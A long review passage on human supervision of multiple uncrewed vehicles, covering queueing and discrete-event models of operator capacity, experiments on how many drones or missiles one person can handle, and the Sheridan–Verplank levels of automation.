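A real operator whose task list is empty turns to other work instead of waiting for the next request. DiVita, Morris and Osga (2005), in *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory*, included this behavior in a model for the US Navy. They studied operators whose display listed tasks as the combat system identified them. If a task arrived while an operator was doing other work, such as studying the tactical map, it had to wait until the operator looked back at the list. Queueing theorists call such an absence a vacation, although the operator is still working.

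If vacations are exponentially distributed, the result is simple:

average wait = ordinary queueing wait + average length of a vacation.

The full length of an average vacation counts, even though many tasks arrive when the operator is at the task list, because a vacation also delays tasks that arrive later and have to wait behind the first one. The same paper extends the model to two priority levels. Urgent tasks go to the front of the line but don't interrupt a task the operator has already started.

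DiVita and colleagues compared the model with one air warfare coordinator, who was part of a four-person team in a simulated scenario in the Sea of Japan. New tasks arrived about every 42 seconds, and the coordinator spent about 20 seconds on each, including the time to select it. Vacations averaged about 8.5 seconds, but the researchers took this figure from a separate step-by-step model of the operator's actions because they found vacations hard to measure in the data.

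The first version of their model assumed exponentially distributed task times and overestimated the average wait by about 21 percent. The coordinator's real times varied less, with fewer very short and very long tasks. When the researchers used a distribution fitted to the observed times instead, the model gave an average wait of 20.3 seconds, almost exactly the observed wait. Errors ranged from about 0.2 to 3 percent across the measures. Without the vacations, the predicted wait would have been about 12 seconds, so these brief spells of other work accounted for roughly two fifths of the wait.

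This is a close fit, but the data come from one person doing 46 tasks in 33 minutes. The researchers also adjusted the shape of the task-time distribution to fit the same data they then compared with the model. They chose the first 33 minutes of a 90-minute scenario because tasks arrived at a steady rate then, and they say changing rates would need a more sophisticated model. The assumption of a steady rate would not hold in a strike mission with three problems in one minute and none in the next ten.

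Vacations help explain some of the waiting that the basic queue misses, because an attentive operator can have good reasons to look elsewhere. They don't explain why operators using the active display in the four-drone experiment became absorbed in the schedule and stayed away while drones were waiting. In the Navy's model, the operator leaves only when the list is empty and soon comes back.

Navy researchers later extended the approach to vehicles. According to Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, they modified an MIT simulator so that one operator used uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines to defend an oil platform. A boat had to identify each unknown vessel before a submarine could attack it. The researchers modelled the operator, the software and the vehicles as a network of queues, in which a task could pass from one to another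 and back. This matters for mixed teams because a task may have to wait for a boat even when the operator is free.

### How to build a simulation of a watch

Formulas become unwieldy when vehicles differ, priorities change and operators miss things. A discrete-event simulation handles these complications by running through a mission on a computer, jumping from one event to the next.

First, the modeller lists the events that create work, such as a drone reaching its target, a new threat or a technical fault, and decides how often each occurs. The computer draws the times of these events at random from a distribution. Service times, meaning how long the operator takes to deal with each event, have a separate distribution for each kind of task, because answering a message is quicker than planning a new route. The modeller then sets a rule for which waiting vehicle the operator helps first,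 such as the most urgent, the most valuable or the first in line. Finally, the model must include lapses of attention, which delay the operator in noticing that a vehicle needs help.

Suppose that in one run the first drone needs help after 100 seconds, and the operator responds at once and takes 45 seconds. The second drone needs help at 110 seconds, so it queues until 145. The computer then randomly draws a 60-second lapse in attention, so the operator turns to the second drone at 205. By then it has waited 95 seconds, 35 in the queue and 60 unnoticed. The simulation continues until the mission ends, records the score and the waits, and starts again with new random draws. After thousands of runs, the modeller can see both the average result and how much results vary, and can add a fifth drone by changing one number.

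A model's predictions depend heavily on where its distributions come from. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009) take them from logs of people at work, which record at each moment which vehicle the operator is dealing with and the state of every vehicle. They extract four kinds of sample from these logs: how a vehicle's state changes while the operator attends to it, how it changes while the operator leaves it alone, how long the operator takes to move to another vehicle, and which vehicle the operator picks.

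The simulated operator then repeats a short cycle. The program draws a switching time and lets all the vehicles continue for that long. It picks a vehicle based on the choices real operators made in similar situations, then draws a recorded interaction to determine what happens to that vehicle. When the interaction ends, the program draws a recorded period of neglect for the vehicle and the cycle starts again. The program is more likely to draw samples from similar vehicle states and similar points in the mission, because people behave differently in the last minute than in the first.

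If an operator returned to a vehicle after 40 seconds, the logs don't show what it would have done if left for two minutes, so the modeller has to estimate this from similar cases. The switching time also combines several activities. An operator who pauses for ten seconds may be choosing between vehicles, checking that all is well or not paying attention, and Crandall and colleagues don't try to separate these.

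### How well did the predictions match what people did?

A stringent test of a model is to use data collected with one number of vehicles to predict the result with another. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) did this with 12 participants, who supervised two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze. Before a robot could pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for checking a sensor image. Any robot still inside at the end was lost, which deducted a point from the score. Participants did best with four to six robots.

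The researchers then applied four published methods for predicting fan-out to the data from each team size, and none consistently gave four to six. The basic formula did so with data from six or eight robots, but its answer rose almost in step with the number of robots in the session because measured neglect time rose too. People with two robots had time to keep correcting their routes, which made the robots seem to need frequent help. People with eight left each robot alone until it arrived. Measured interaction time hardly changed, differing by little more than two seconds between two robots and eight.

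The formula with wait times gave much steadier answers because longer waits in the larger teams offset the longer neglect times. But the answers were too low, so the formula doesn't give a true upper limit, at least for this task. Counting queueing twice would produce low answers, though this experiment can't show that it was the cause.

Crandall and Cummings also ran an early version of their simulation 10,000 times for each prediction. It reproduced the general trend in objects collected and robots lost, but its predictions were slightly pessimistic. They were less accurate for team sizes further from the one that supplied the data, and those based on two-robot teams were the least accurate. People became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew, so a simulated operator built from two-robot sessions made better choices than real people did with eight robots.

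Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, ran a larger test with 64 people and the same maze task. They report that a model built from one version of the system described that version accurately and made reasonably good predictions when the researchers changed the display or the vehicles' autonomy. This is closer to what a designer needs, since the model was built without data from the altered versions. Predicting the effect of a new display may be easier than predicting the effect of more vehicles, because the way operators divide their attention may change less.

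Many simulations use the same distribution for the delay before an operator notices a problem, however busy the operator is. Donmez and colleagues found in an experiment with 74 participants that these delays grow with utilization, so they built that relationship into their simulation. The simulation then reproduced the observed results more accurately and made better predictions for other combinations of vehicles. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme, Mekdeci and colleagues (2008) had already extended this kind of simulation to teams of different vehicle types and validated it against experimental results.

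These studies make a good case for using simulations instead of the formulas when there are data to build the simulations from. But Cummings is an author of all of them, so they are not fully independent of each other. The maze studies and the experiment with 74 participants also used simulated vehicles, which lose their position or break down only if they are programmed to.

### When the models fail

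The basic formula requires identical vehicles. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues proposed checking whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. If one drone in the example can fly alone for only 60 seconds, the operator can help just two others in that time, so the check allows a team of three. But if the operator returned to the demanding drone after every two others, they could look after six ordinary drones as well, for a total of seven. The order in which the operator helps the drones can therefore matter as much as the times, but the check doesn't account for it.

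The models also assume that the vehicles are independent. When they aren't, the effect can help or hurt the operator. Crandall and colleagues used measurements from 13 people to predict how quickly another 24 would find goals in a maze with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex ones, teams with the less capable robots finished much faster than predicted, because any robot could collect any goal. People spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one of them and ignored the rest. Dependence hurts if, for example, a submarine can't attack until a boat has identified the target, because a delay to the boat also delays the submarine. For a swarm that takes orders as a group, dividing a single vehicle's neglect time by its interaction time is of little use.

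The task sometimes limits the number of useful robots before the operator's capacity does. In Olsen and Wood's early tests, all the robots started in one corner of the maze and got in each other's way, so measured fan-out was low until the researchers spread the starting points around the edge. Similarly, ten robots are of little use in a search with two targets, however easy they are to supervise.

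The times are rarely stable either. Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by timing how long robots kept going without a user. This overestimated it, because real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust a robot to find its way. Neglect time also depends on speed, since a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. In their tests, slowing the simplest robots to a third of their top speed raised fan-out from 0.9 to 2.5, but each robot covered less ground. A slow radio link also changes the times, as a later section explains.

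In all these models, the operator deals with one vehicle at a time. Cummings and Mitchell defend this for complex problems, which people generally solve one after another. It is a reasonable approximation for replanning a route, but less suitable for an operator who listens to a radio call while watching the map. Switching between drones also takes time, because the operator has to remember what the next one was doing. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't separate this time from the rest of interaction time because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone, but not when the operator had understood its situation.

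The formulas also can't predict what people will do when they have too many vehicles. An operator who can handle six vehicles but has eight could leave two parked and do no worse than with six. In the maze task, Crandall and Cummings found that people with eight vehicles typically sent out more than six in the first minute. Near the end, they often had too many in the maze, tried to get them all out at once and lost some. Performance fell, partly because people misjudged their own limits.

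Finally, a limit based on time ignores the consequences of delays, and the same delay can matter far more on a strike than on a photographic mission. Cummings, Nehme and Crandall (2007), in *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs*, therefore extended the time-based models with one that relates the operator's performance to the cost and complexity of the mission. A designer can use such a model to stop adding drones when the next one would do more harm through delays and mistakes than it contributes, even if the operator has time to spare.

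## How many vehicles have people handled in experiments?

In experiments, the limit for one operator has ranged from a single vehicle to about 15, mostly because the operators had very different jobs. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) found in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* that pilots missed more targets when they had a second drone. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) reported that one person could redirect up to 12 cruise missiles in flight. The figure of 15 comes from the health checks by Porat and colleagues described earlier. Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre compared three drones with five at the US Air Force Academy.

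The table lists these results alongside two experiments described earlier: the four-drone strike missions in which Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times, and the maze task with up to eight robots. All the vehicles were simulated.

| Study | Participants | Vehicles | The operator's job | Where performance fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | 36 student pilots | 1 or 2 drones | Fly to targets, search the ground, watch for faults | At 2, mainly in the search |
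| Nelson and colleagues | 24 people from the Air Force Academy | 3 or 5 drones | Monitor the drones | At 5 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12, mostly military | 4 drones | Reroute, reschedule and strike | At 4, when the session was busy |
| The maze task | 12 people | 2 to 8 robots | Fetch objects and get the robots out | Above 6 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | 42 US Navy personnel | 8, 12 or 16 missiles | Redirect missiles to new targets | At 16 |
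| Porat and colleagues, health checks | 5 drone operators | 5 to 20 drones | Notice faults | At about 17 |
| Porat and colleagues, missions | 10 drone and sensor operators | 3 drones | Guard a building, follow a car, scan a shoreline | At 3 |
| Porat and colleagues, ground vehicles | 3 robot operators | 1 vehicle | Drive and look for hazards | At 1 |

### What a second drone costs

In an experiment published as a journal article in 2005, Wickens, Dixon and Chang recruited aviation students with at least a private pilot's licence. They assigned 12 to each of three versions of a simulator, and everyone flew one mission with one drone and another with two. Each drone had its own screen, joystick and keypad. Each mission had ten legs. During a leg, the pilot searched the camera picture for a camouflaged bunker and watched four gauges for faults. At the end of the leg, the pilot circled a building,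 zoomed in and answered a question, such as how many tanks stood beside it.

In the first version, pilots steered by twisting the joystick while the computer held the drone's speed and altitude. The audio version kept manual steering but added spoken instructions and an alarm for each fault. In the autopilot version, pilots typed in the coordinates of the next building and the drone flew there by itself.

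| Version | Bunkers found, with one drone and with two | Faults noticed | Average time to notice a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 57%, 40% | 85%, 73% | 7.2 s, 10.9 s |
| Audio | 45%, 28% | 92%, 98% | 3.6 s, 3.9 s |
| Autopilot | 92%, 79% | 93%, 83% | 8.3 s, 11.2 s |

In the main mission, pilots steered two drones as accurately as one, with no significant difference in how well they answered the questions about the buildings. Wickens and colleagues think the pilots kept up their performance on these tasks by giving them priority. Performance fell mainly in the search for bunkers, where the success rate dropped by 13 to 17 percentage points in every version. If the researchers had scored only the main targets, two drones would have looked about as easy as one.

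The autopilot made more difference to the search than the second drone did. Pilots with two drones and an autopilot found 79 percent of the bunkers. Pilots steering a single drone manually found 57 percent, partly because they strayed off course and about a quarter of the bunkers never appeared on camera. The autopilot also freed pilots' attention for the search. Pilots steering two drones manually found only 52 percent of the bunkers that appeared on camera.

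Whether one person can handle two of these drones depends on the mission. Each drone had its own route and bunkers, so finding 40 percent of the bunkers with two drones means finding more in total than finding 57 percent with one. Flying both is better when the goal is to find as many bunkers as possible. Flying only one, preferably with an autopilot, is better when missing a bunker on a particular route could be disastrous.

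Pilots also lost time when both drones needed attention at once. In the manual version, two overlapping jobs took longer than they would have one after the other, apparently because pilots kept switching between them. Alarms reduced this delay, since a pilot can hear an alarm from one drone while looking at the other drone's screen.

Motivation may matter too. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, pilots inspecting a target often failed to respond to alarms. This time, the best two pilots in each group of six won $10 and $5, and pilots with alarms noticed nearly every fault. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the earlier pilots had chosen to finish one job before starting another. That is plausible, but they did not compare pilots with and without prizes in the same experiment.

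### Redirecting twelve missiles

The Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that operators can redirect after launch. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain had US Navy personnel monitor 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and reassign them when urgent targets appeared, while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three performance measures and had poorer situation awareness, so the limit for this task was somewhere between 12 and 16. The 70 percent utilization rule is based partly on this experiment.

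The number is as high as 12 because the missiles flew and navigated by themselves, so the operator only had to decide which one should go where. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) point out in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that a missile makes a fast, one-way trip, which leaves little time or fuel for anything except changing its goal. A reconnaissance drone can circle for hours while sending back video, so someone who can redirect 12 missiles could not necessarily watch the video from 12 drones.

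They also cite an air traffic control study in which controllers handled up to 11 aircraft. The number is similar, but airliners have their own pilots.

### Fifteen drones, three drones or one ground vehicle

The experiments by Porat and colleagues are useful because similar groups of people did different jobs. The participants were reserve soldiers with two to ten years of experience operating drones, ground robots or military sensors.

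Five of them did the health checks. A display of every drone's readings, with the faulty ones coloured, replaced the paper list and cut the time per drone from five minutes to two. The operators noticed most faults within seconds and did as well with ten drones as with five. The researchers then grouped the readings into four categories and added drones one at a time, up to 20. At the 17th, the operators said they felt they were losing control. A later version showed each drone as a single icon on the map and alerted the operators if one left its route. They then noticed a stray drone in about five seconds instead of three minutes, and could supervise 15 to 17 drones.

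The researchers next added graphs of how each reading had changed over time, to help operators find the cause of a fault. Finding it had taken 13 minutes on average, but with the graphs it took less than five minutes in 95 percent of cases. But the graphs also lowered the number of drones each operator could supervise to ten, because operators spent more of their time on diagnosis. Supervising more drones would have meant leaving more faults unexplained.

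The figure of 15 is somewhat uncertain. The same five people tried every version, at least a month apart, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The upper limit also depended partly on when participants said they were overloaded.

In the mission experiments, ten operators first followed a vehicle through city streets with either one drone or a linked pair. With the pair, the operator controlled one drone's camera, and the other drone positioned itself to match. Operators kept the target locked 42 percent of the time with the pair and 31 percent with a single drone. Many used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up without being told to.

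Three drones with separate jobs were much harder to handle. Two watched the entrances to a building and the third scanned a shoreline, until a suspicious vehicle left the building and the operator had to follow it. Each four-minute scenario contained eight events, no two at the same time. Three of the ten operators completed the scenarios with some success, and the other seven gave up.

Yet one operator could manage three drones when all three watched the same building, with the help of new tools such as drawing a path for a camera to follow automatically. Single operators missed 3 percent of the vehicles entering or leaving, compared with 1 percent for a team of three without the tools. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for single operators, and took 13 minutes to get the mission running steadily, compared with three and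 a half. Because the single operators had both new tools and overlapping views, the experiment can't show how much each helped. With four drones, single operators felt lost, and some ignored one of the video feeds.

The ground vehicles, which patrolled a border fence at 7 kilometres per hour, gave the lowest number in the series. One person normally drove while another watched for obstacles and for hazards on the fence. When one person did both jobs, they missed 6 percent of obstacles instead of 3 and took nine seconds to identify a hazard instead of three. When they didn't have to drive, the same people could watch the cameras of five vehicles almost as well as an observer normally watched one, missing 4 percent of obstacles. Those five vehicles would still need other people or an automated system to drive them.

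Porat and colleagues recommend two drones per operator, rising to three when needed. They would allow up to six if the drones cover related areas. More drones may not be worth having, because in a separate simulation of an urban mission that the researchers cite, the first two drones helped most and those beyond the fourth added almost nothing to the area covered.

### Why the limits differ so much

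The nested loops described earlier explain much of this variation. An operator who has to drive or fly can barely manage one vehicle. If software does that but the operator still has to plan routes and study video, the number rises to a few. It reaches a dozen or more if software also navigates, or if the operator has only one narrow task, such as noticing faults.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues looked for this pattern across earlier studies. For each, they estimated how much of the navigation and mission management the software did, and recorded the largest number of vehicles an operator had controlled effectively. Besides the experiments already described, they included work by Ruff and colleagues on up to four drones, by Dunlap on combat drones that proposed their own plans, and by Lewis and colleagues on munitions that search an area for targets. Software stabilised the vehicles in every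 case, so the table shows only the two outer loops. It uses "consent" and "exception" as before.

| Experiment | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues, manual | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Wickens and colleagues, autopilot | Software, by consent | Operator | 2 |
| Ruff and colleagues | Software, by consent or exception | Software, by consent | 4 |
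| Dunlap | Software, by consent | Software, by consent | 4 |
| Strike drones, by Cummings and others | Software, by consent | Software offers options or acts by consent | 5 |
| Lewis and colleagues | Software alone | Software, by consent or exception | 8 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Software alone | Software, by consent | 12 |

The trend is clear, but some of the numbers in the last column don't mean much. Wickens and colleagues tested no more than two drones, and Ruff and colleagues no more than four, so people might have been able to handle more. The figure of five strike drones comes from a model, which predicted that performance would be best with two to four and would fall significantly beyond about five. In most of the studies, expert observers judged whether performance was acceptable, without a common standard. Counting two drones as manageable for pilots with an autopilot, for example,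 means accepting that they found 79 percent of the bunkers instead of 92 percent.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues acknowledge that their automation ratings are approximate and that the original studies weren't designed for this comparison. They write that the jump to 8 to 12 vehicles appears only when software can act by exception in navigation or mission management. Their ratings suggest that navigation matters more, since the missile operators still approved each mission decision, but neither they nor the operators in Lewis and colleagues' study had to navigate. With only two such experiments, both involving munitions that don't return, the effect of automation is hard to separate from the effect of the task.

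The number also depends on whether the vehicles are independent or coordinated, and on who coordinates them. Lewis and colleagues assumed that the munitions would automatically select which of them was best placed to attack, leaving the operator to set general goals. That makes eight munitions easier to supervise, but Cummings, Bruni and colleagues note that such abilities were not yet operational. The linked pair of drones in Porat and colleagues' experiment worked in a similar way on a smaller scale. The job gets harder if the operator has to coordinate the vehicles. ASSURE, the research group working for the US aviation regulator, listed the supervisor's tasks in two imagined operations, drone deliveries and a coordinated mission to set controlled fires along a ridge. The fire mission involved nearly twice as many different tasks with far fewer drones.

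### What about 100 papers leave out

In the about 100 papers that ASSURE reviewed, the groups ranged from 2 to 20 vehicles, and the most common missions were surveillance, reconnaissance, identifying targets and searching. Most of the papers reported simulations with human participants. None reported a field study with vehicles flying missions like those the regulator expects. (The field exercise with more than 100 robots, discussed later, used a swarm that took orders in groups.) Most simulators didn't reproduce realistic aircraft control, and some studies tested only how people watched video feeds. Participants generally had neither a drone pilot's certificate nor other flying experience, unlike those in several of the studies above.

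Studies most often used questionnaires to measure workload, trust and situation awareness. Many also measured accuracy, but very few recorded collisions, lost drones or airspace violations. This is a serious gap for a regulator deciding whether to let one person operate several drones, because an operator can find every target and still let two drones come dangerously close to each other.

Self-ratings can't fill that gap, because people who feel busier don't always perform worse. Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012) reviewed 53 works for Canada's defence department in *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review*. They concluded that adding vehicles generally increases workload and reduces situation awareness, but has inconsistent effects on performance. Some of the inconsistency may come from the choice of measure, since the pilots with two drones did worse at finding bunkers but not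 at inspecting buildings.

ASSURE also found little research on take-off and landing. Most studies covered only the cruise phase, when a drone may need the least help. A delivery operator supervising 20 drones would have one taking off or landing much more often than an operator supervising two.

### One hundred drones in a computer model

Because the experiments stopped at 20 vehicles, ASSURE's researchers used computer models to study larger operations. In one model, a single supervisor in a climate-controlled room watched up to 100 identical delivery drones, each on its own route. In the other, the fire mission, one person supervised up to 11 drones of different types, some dropping small spheres that start fires while others kept watch.

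The researchers used IMPRINT Pro, the task-modelling tool described earlier. The tool normally adds the same workload for every extra drone, which they considered unrealistic. They found no suitable measurements of how workload grows in groups larger than about 10 to 15, so they chose a logarithmic curve based on research into how long people take to search a display. On such a curve, going from 50 drones to 100 adds only as much workload as going from 10 to 20. This assumption makes large fleets look more manageable than the tool's original setting would.

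They ran the delivery model 8,875 times without emergencies, varying the number of drones, the number launched together, and the length of shifts and breaks. Shift and break lengths made no significant difference to workload. The number of drones and the number launched together often had the largest effects, but most effects were small or negligible.

In another 11,700 runs, the supervisor had to deal with a lost control link, a mid-air collision or an emergency in the airspace. Workload rose slightly when the supervisor could pass the affected drones to a colleague who dealt only with unexpected events, and rose more when the supervisor had to handle a lost link or a collision alone. The airspace emergency reduced workload overall because it grounded drones and left fewer to watch. Because the easiest cases relied on a second person and the model also included a ground team to recover drones,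 counting only the supervisor would overstate how many drones each worker could handle.

In the fire model, workload depended mainly on the number of drones. Reducing the supervisor's sleep from eight hours a night to six or four mostly made tasks take longer. In the delivery model, lack of sleep barely affected workload, but the researchers did not examine whether the supervisor became slower or less accurate.

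The models calculate a supervisor's workload under assumptions the researchers chose, but they can't show whether a real person would notice one failing drone among 100. ASSURE therefore goes too far when it says the models demonstrate a supervisor's ability to monitor multiple drones safely, and the limits of that ability. The models also assume that a supervisor finishes dealing with an emergency before returning to normal monitoring, because the researchers had difficulty modelling someone who does both at once. The project had planned to test people in a simulator, but in 2021 it dropped those tests and expanded the modelling instead. The researchers gave the lack of a suitable system as one reason.

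### When the number of drones changes

Most experiments keep the number of vehicles constant throughout a task. On real missions, drones break down, leave for other jobs or arrive as reinforcements. Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect workload in two studies, with 16 and 18 people recruited online.

Participants watched seven-second clips of a simulated swarm crossing the screen. Each drone was one of four colours, and between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone disappeared. Participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The first study used 4 to 20 drones, and the number either stayed the same from one clip to the next or changed by two. The second used 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16.

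People tended to find a swarm more demanding if they had just watched a slightly larger one. After a small increase in the number of vehicles, they tended to rate their workload the same as, or lower than, when the number had not changed. This effect on workload disappeared when the number changed by eight or more. Small changes hardly affected accuracy, but it fell after increases of eight or more and improved after decreases of that size.

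Hunt and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier effort lingers after a small change, while a large change causes a mental reset. A simpler possibility is that people who give a rating every few seconds stay close to their last answer unless the new clip is obviously different. That would produce the same pattern in the ratings, though it wouldn't explain the changes in accuracy. The effects in the first study were modest, and the paper reports no significance tests, so chance could explain some of the differences.

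Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could add drones gradually to ease operators into a larger swarm. The experiment gives only weak support for this, because the number of drones changed only between short clips, never during a continuous mission. Participants also had no orders to give or plan to track. The researchers acknowledge that software could often detect a missing drone, and that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

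## How much should the machine decide, and what does that cost?

In the experiments above, one person could usually supervise more vehicles when software did more of the work. A designer who wants ten drones per operator still has to choose how much of each task to hand over. The software could display information, suggest an action, ask permission to carry it out, or act without asking. Each option gives the operator a different job and a different problem to handle when the software fails.

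### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reproduces the scale. The right-hand column below applies it to a drone that has arrived over a suspected missile launcher.

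| Level | What the computer does | Over the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator makes every decision and gives every command |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every available weapon and direction of attack |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends attacking from the north |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Attacks if the operator presses "approve" |
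| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Attacks in 30 seconds unless the operator presses "stop" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Attacks and reports the result |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | Attacks and reports if the operator asks |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the human | Attacks and reports only what its rules class as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Attacks, and the operator has no say |

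Management by consent is level 5 and management by exception is level 6. The numbers rank the levels but don't measure how much they differ. Moving from level 5 to 6 can determine whether the drone attacks, while moving from 7 to 8 changes only what the operator is told afterwards.

### Four stages of a task

The scale describes how a person and a computer share a decision, but a strike involves more than one decision. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided tasks into four stages, which Chen and colleagues list as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Here are two ways to automate the same strike:

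| Stage | Part of the strike | Software finds the target | Software fires the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Search the camera picture for vehicles | Software marks every vehicle | Operator searches |
| Analysing it | Work out whether a vehicle is a launcher | Software identifies it | Operator identifies it |
| Deciding | Choose whether and when to attack | Operator chooses | Software chooses, and the operator can veto |
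| Acting | Arm and release the weapon | Operator does it | Software does it |

Both designs are highly automated at two stages and barely automated at the other two, so a single number would describe neither, and neither can be called more automated overall. They also fail differently. In one, if the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, the operator still has to decide whether to attack it and may catch the error. In the other, if the operator makes that mistake, the software will attack the lorry unless the operator reconsiders in time.

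*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested partial automation in which the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots made larger tracking errors under manual control than with either partial or full automation. On a monitoring task, they responded faster with partial automation than with full automation. The paper recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot because of these results. This performance argument is separate from the legal and ethical arguments for human control.

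The most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone simulator fired unless the operator vetoed the strike. If a superior cancelled a target, the operator had to read about it in a chat message, connect it to the right drone and stop the strike. The highly automated last stage therefore depended on a person doing the earlier stages correctly.

### What happened when researchers changed the level

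Ruff, Narayanan and Draper tested three levels of automation in 2002, using one, two and four simulated drones. According to Mitchell and colleagues, management by consent gave better performance and situation awareness than either manual control or management by exception, although operators did not always rate its workload as lower. Under manual control, performance fell sharply as the number of drones rose, since one person has little time to do everything by hand for four drones. Management by consent may have beaten management by exception, even though it requires more work from the operator, because having to approve each action kept people involved.

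A second study, presented by Ruff and others in 2004, did not repeat that result. With two or four drones, performance and workload did not differ significantly between management by consent and management by exception. People using management by exception tended to carry out the software's proposal themselves before its time limit ran out. In a follow-up with four drones, the researchers varied the time limit. The two modes still did not differ, but shorter limits raised workload and worsened performance.

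These participants used a level 6 system much like a level 5 one, so the level a designer chooses may not be the level people work at. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the participants either weren't evaluating the software's recommendations properly or didn't trust it to act. If they weren't evaluating the recommendations properly, requiring consent would add little protection, because an operator can approve a bad proposal as quickly as a good one.

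Cummings and Mitchell's results are also hard to reconcile with the 2002 finding. They describe their "active" version, which suggested schedule changes, as the closest of their four to management by consent, although it was level 4, one step below. Yet it distracted operators from the drones and gave the worst results in the busy sessions. Systems only one level apart can still give operators very different things to think about.

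In the busy sessions, operators using the version that fired by itself scored significantly higher than those using the active version, but not significantly higher than those with a plain timeline or a table. They also seemed to understand the current situation best, perhaps because they had less to do and more time to watch the screens. The extra time did not help them anticipate what would happen next.

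Cummings and Mitchell are wary of using management by exception for weapons. Operators using it destroyed more wrong targets than operators using the timeline or the active version, apparently because they let the software fire without checking the latest orders. But operators with the least help also destroyed more wrong targets. The differences between versions were not statistically significant, and eight wrong targets in all are too few to show that management by exception was to blame. The better reason for caution is the harm a single mistaken strike can do, which a high average score can hide.

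### When automation creates work

Automating a task can make it slower. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In the first, people planned routes for one or three simulated drones at three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high because the software sometimes made mistakes, so they spent time checking its routes.

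Checking is especially difficult when operators can't see why the software chose a plan. Mitchell and colleagues describe how Roth and others evaluated software that planned missions for teams of combat drones. People could understand the plans but not the reasons behind them, so they couldn't judge how good a plan was or predict what would happen if they changed it. The operator can trust the plan or work out another one to compare it with, which takes up much of the time the software was meant to save.

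In its next experiments, the laboratory studied two linked tasks. When new photographs were needed, the operator first assigned them to drones and then rerouted the drones to take them. Each task had either low or high automation. Operators completed both tasks faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. They also performed better with similar levels in a follow-up experiment, where the tasks were more frequent and more difficult.

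Ruff and Calhoun interpret this as evidence of mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. Someone who has just let software assign the photographs may expect it to finish the routes as well. This is a problem for designers who want to choose the best level for each part of a job, because the operator has to remember every setting. The experiments varied the level across two tasks. The same confusion could arise if the level varied across the four stages of one task, but the experiments did not test this.

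High automation also made people less watchful. Participants working at the high level tended to miss an error after the routing software had been right several times in a row. A later section covers these errors in detail.

The best arrangement can depend on small features of a task. Ruff and Calhoun describe a comparison of three ways to switch between the cameras of two distant drones. In the first, the picture changed at once. In the other two, the view appeared to fly up from the first drone's surroundings and down to the second's. One of these paused automatically at the top for two seconds, and the other let the operator look around from above and choose when to descend. The flying transition helped people decide where to point the second camera, and the results favoured letting them control the view from above. But Ruff and Calhoun suggest that a longer automatic pause might have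 worked as well, since two seconds may have been too short.

The laboratory also tried changing the level of automation during a mission. When people did badly on several tasks, the software took over more of the image analysis, and when they did well, it gave some back. This improved performance compared with a fixed level. In a further experiment with 24 people, the level changed in response to performance for one group and at set times for the other. The groups did not differ significantly, so the benefit may have come from the change itself, which could have renewed people's attention. The test was inconclusive because the level changed more often in the group with performance triggers.

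### What it costs when the automation fails

Suppose software has been choosing routes for four drones and then shuts down. An operator who chose each route from a short list probably knows where the drones are going and why. An operator who only watched the software choose may have to work that out before planning anything, while all four keep flying. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), compare this to felling trees, because taller trees fall harder. On this view, more automation improves performance and lowers workload while it works, but does more damage when it fails.

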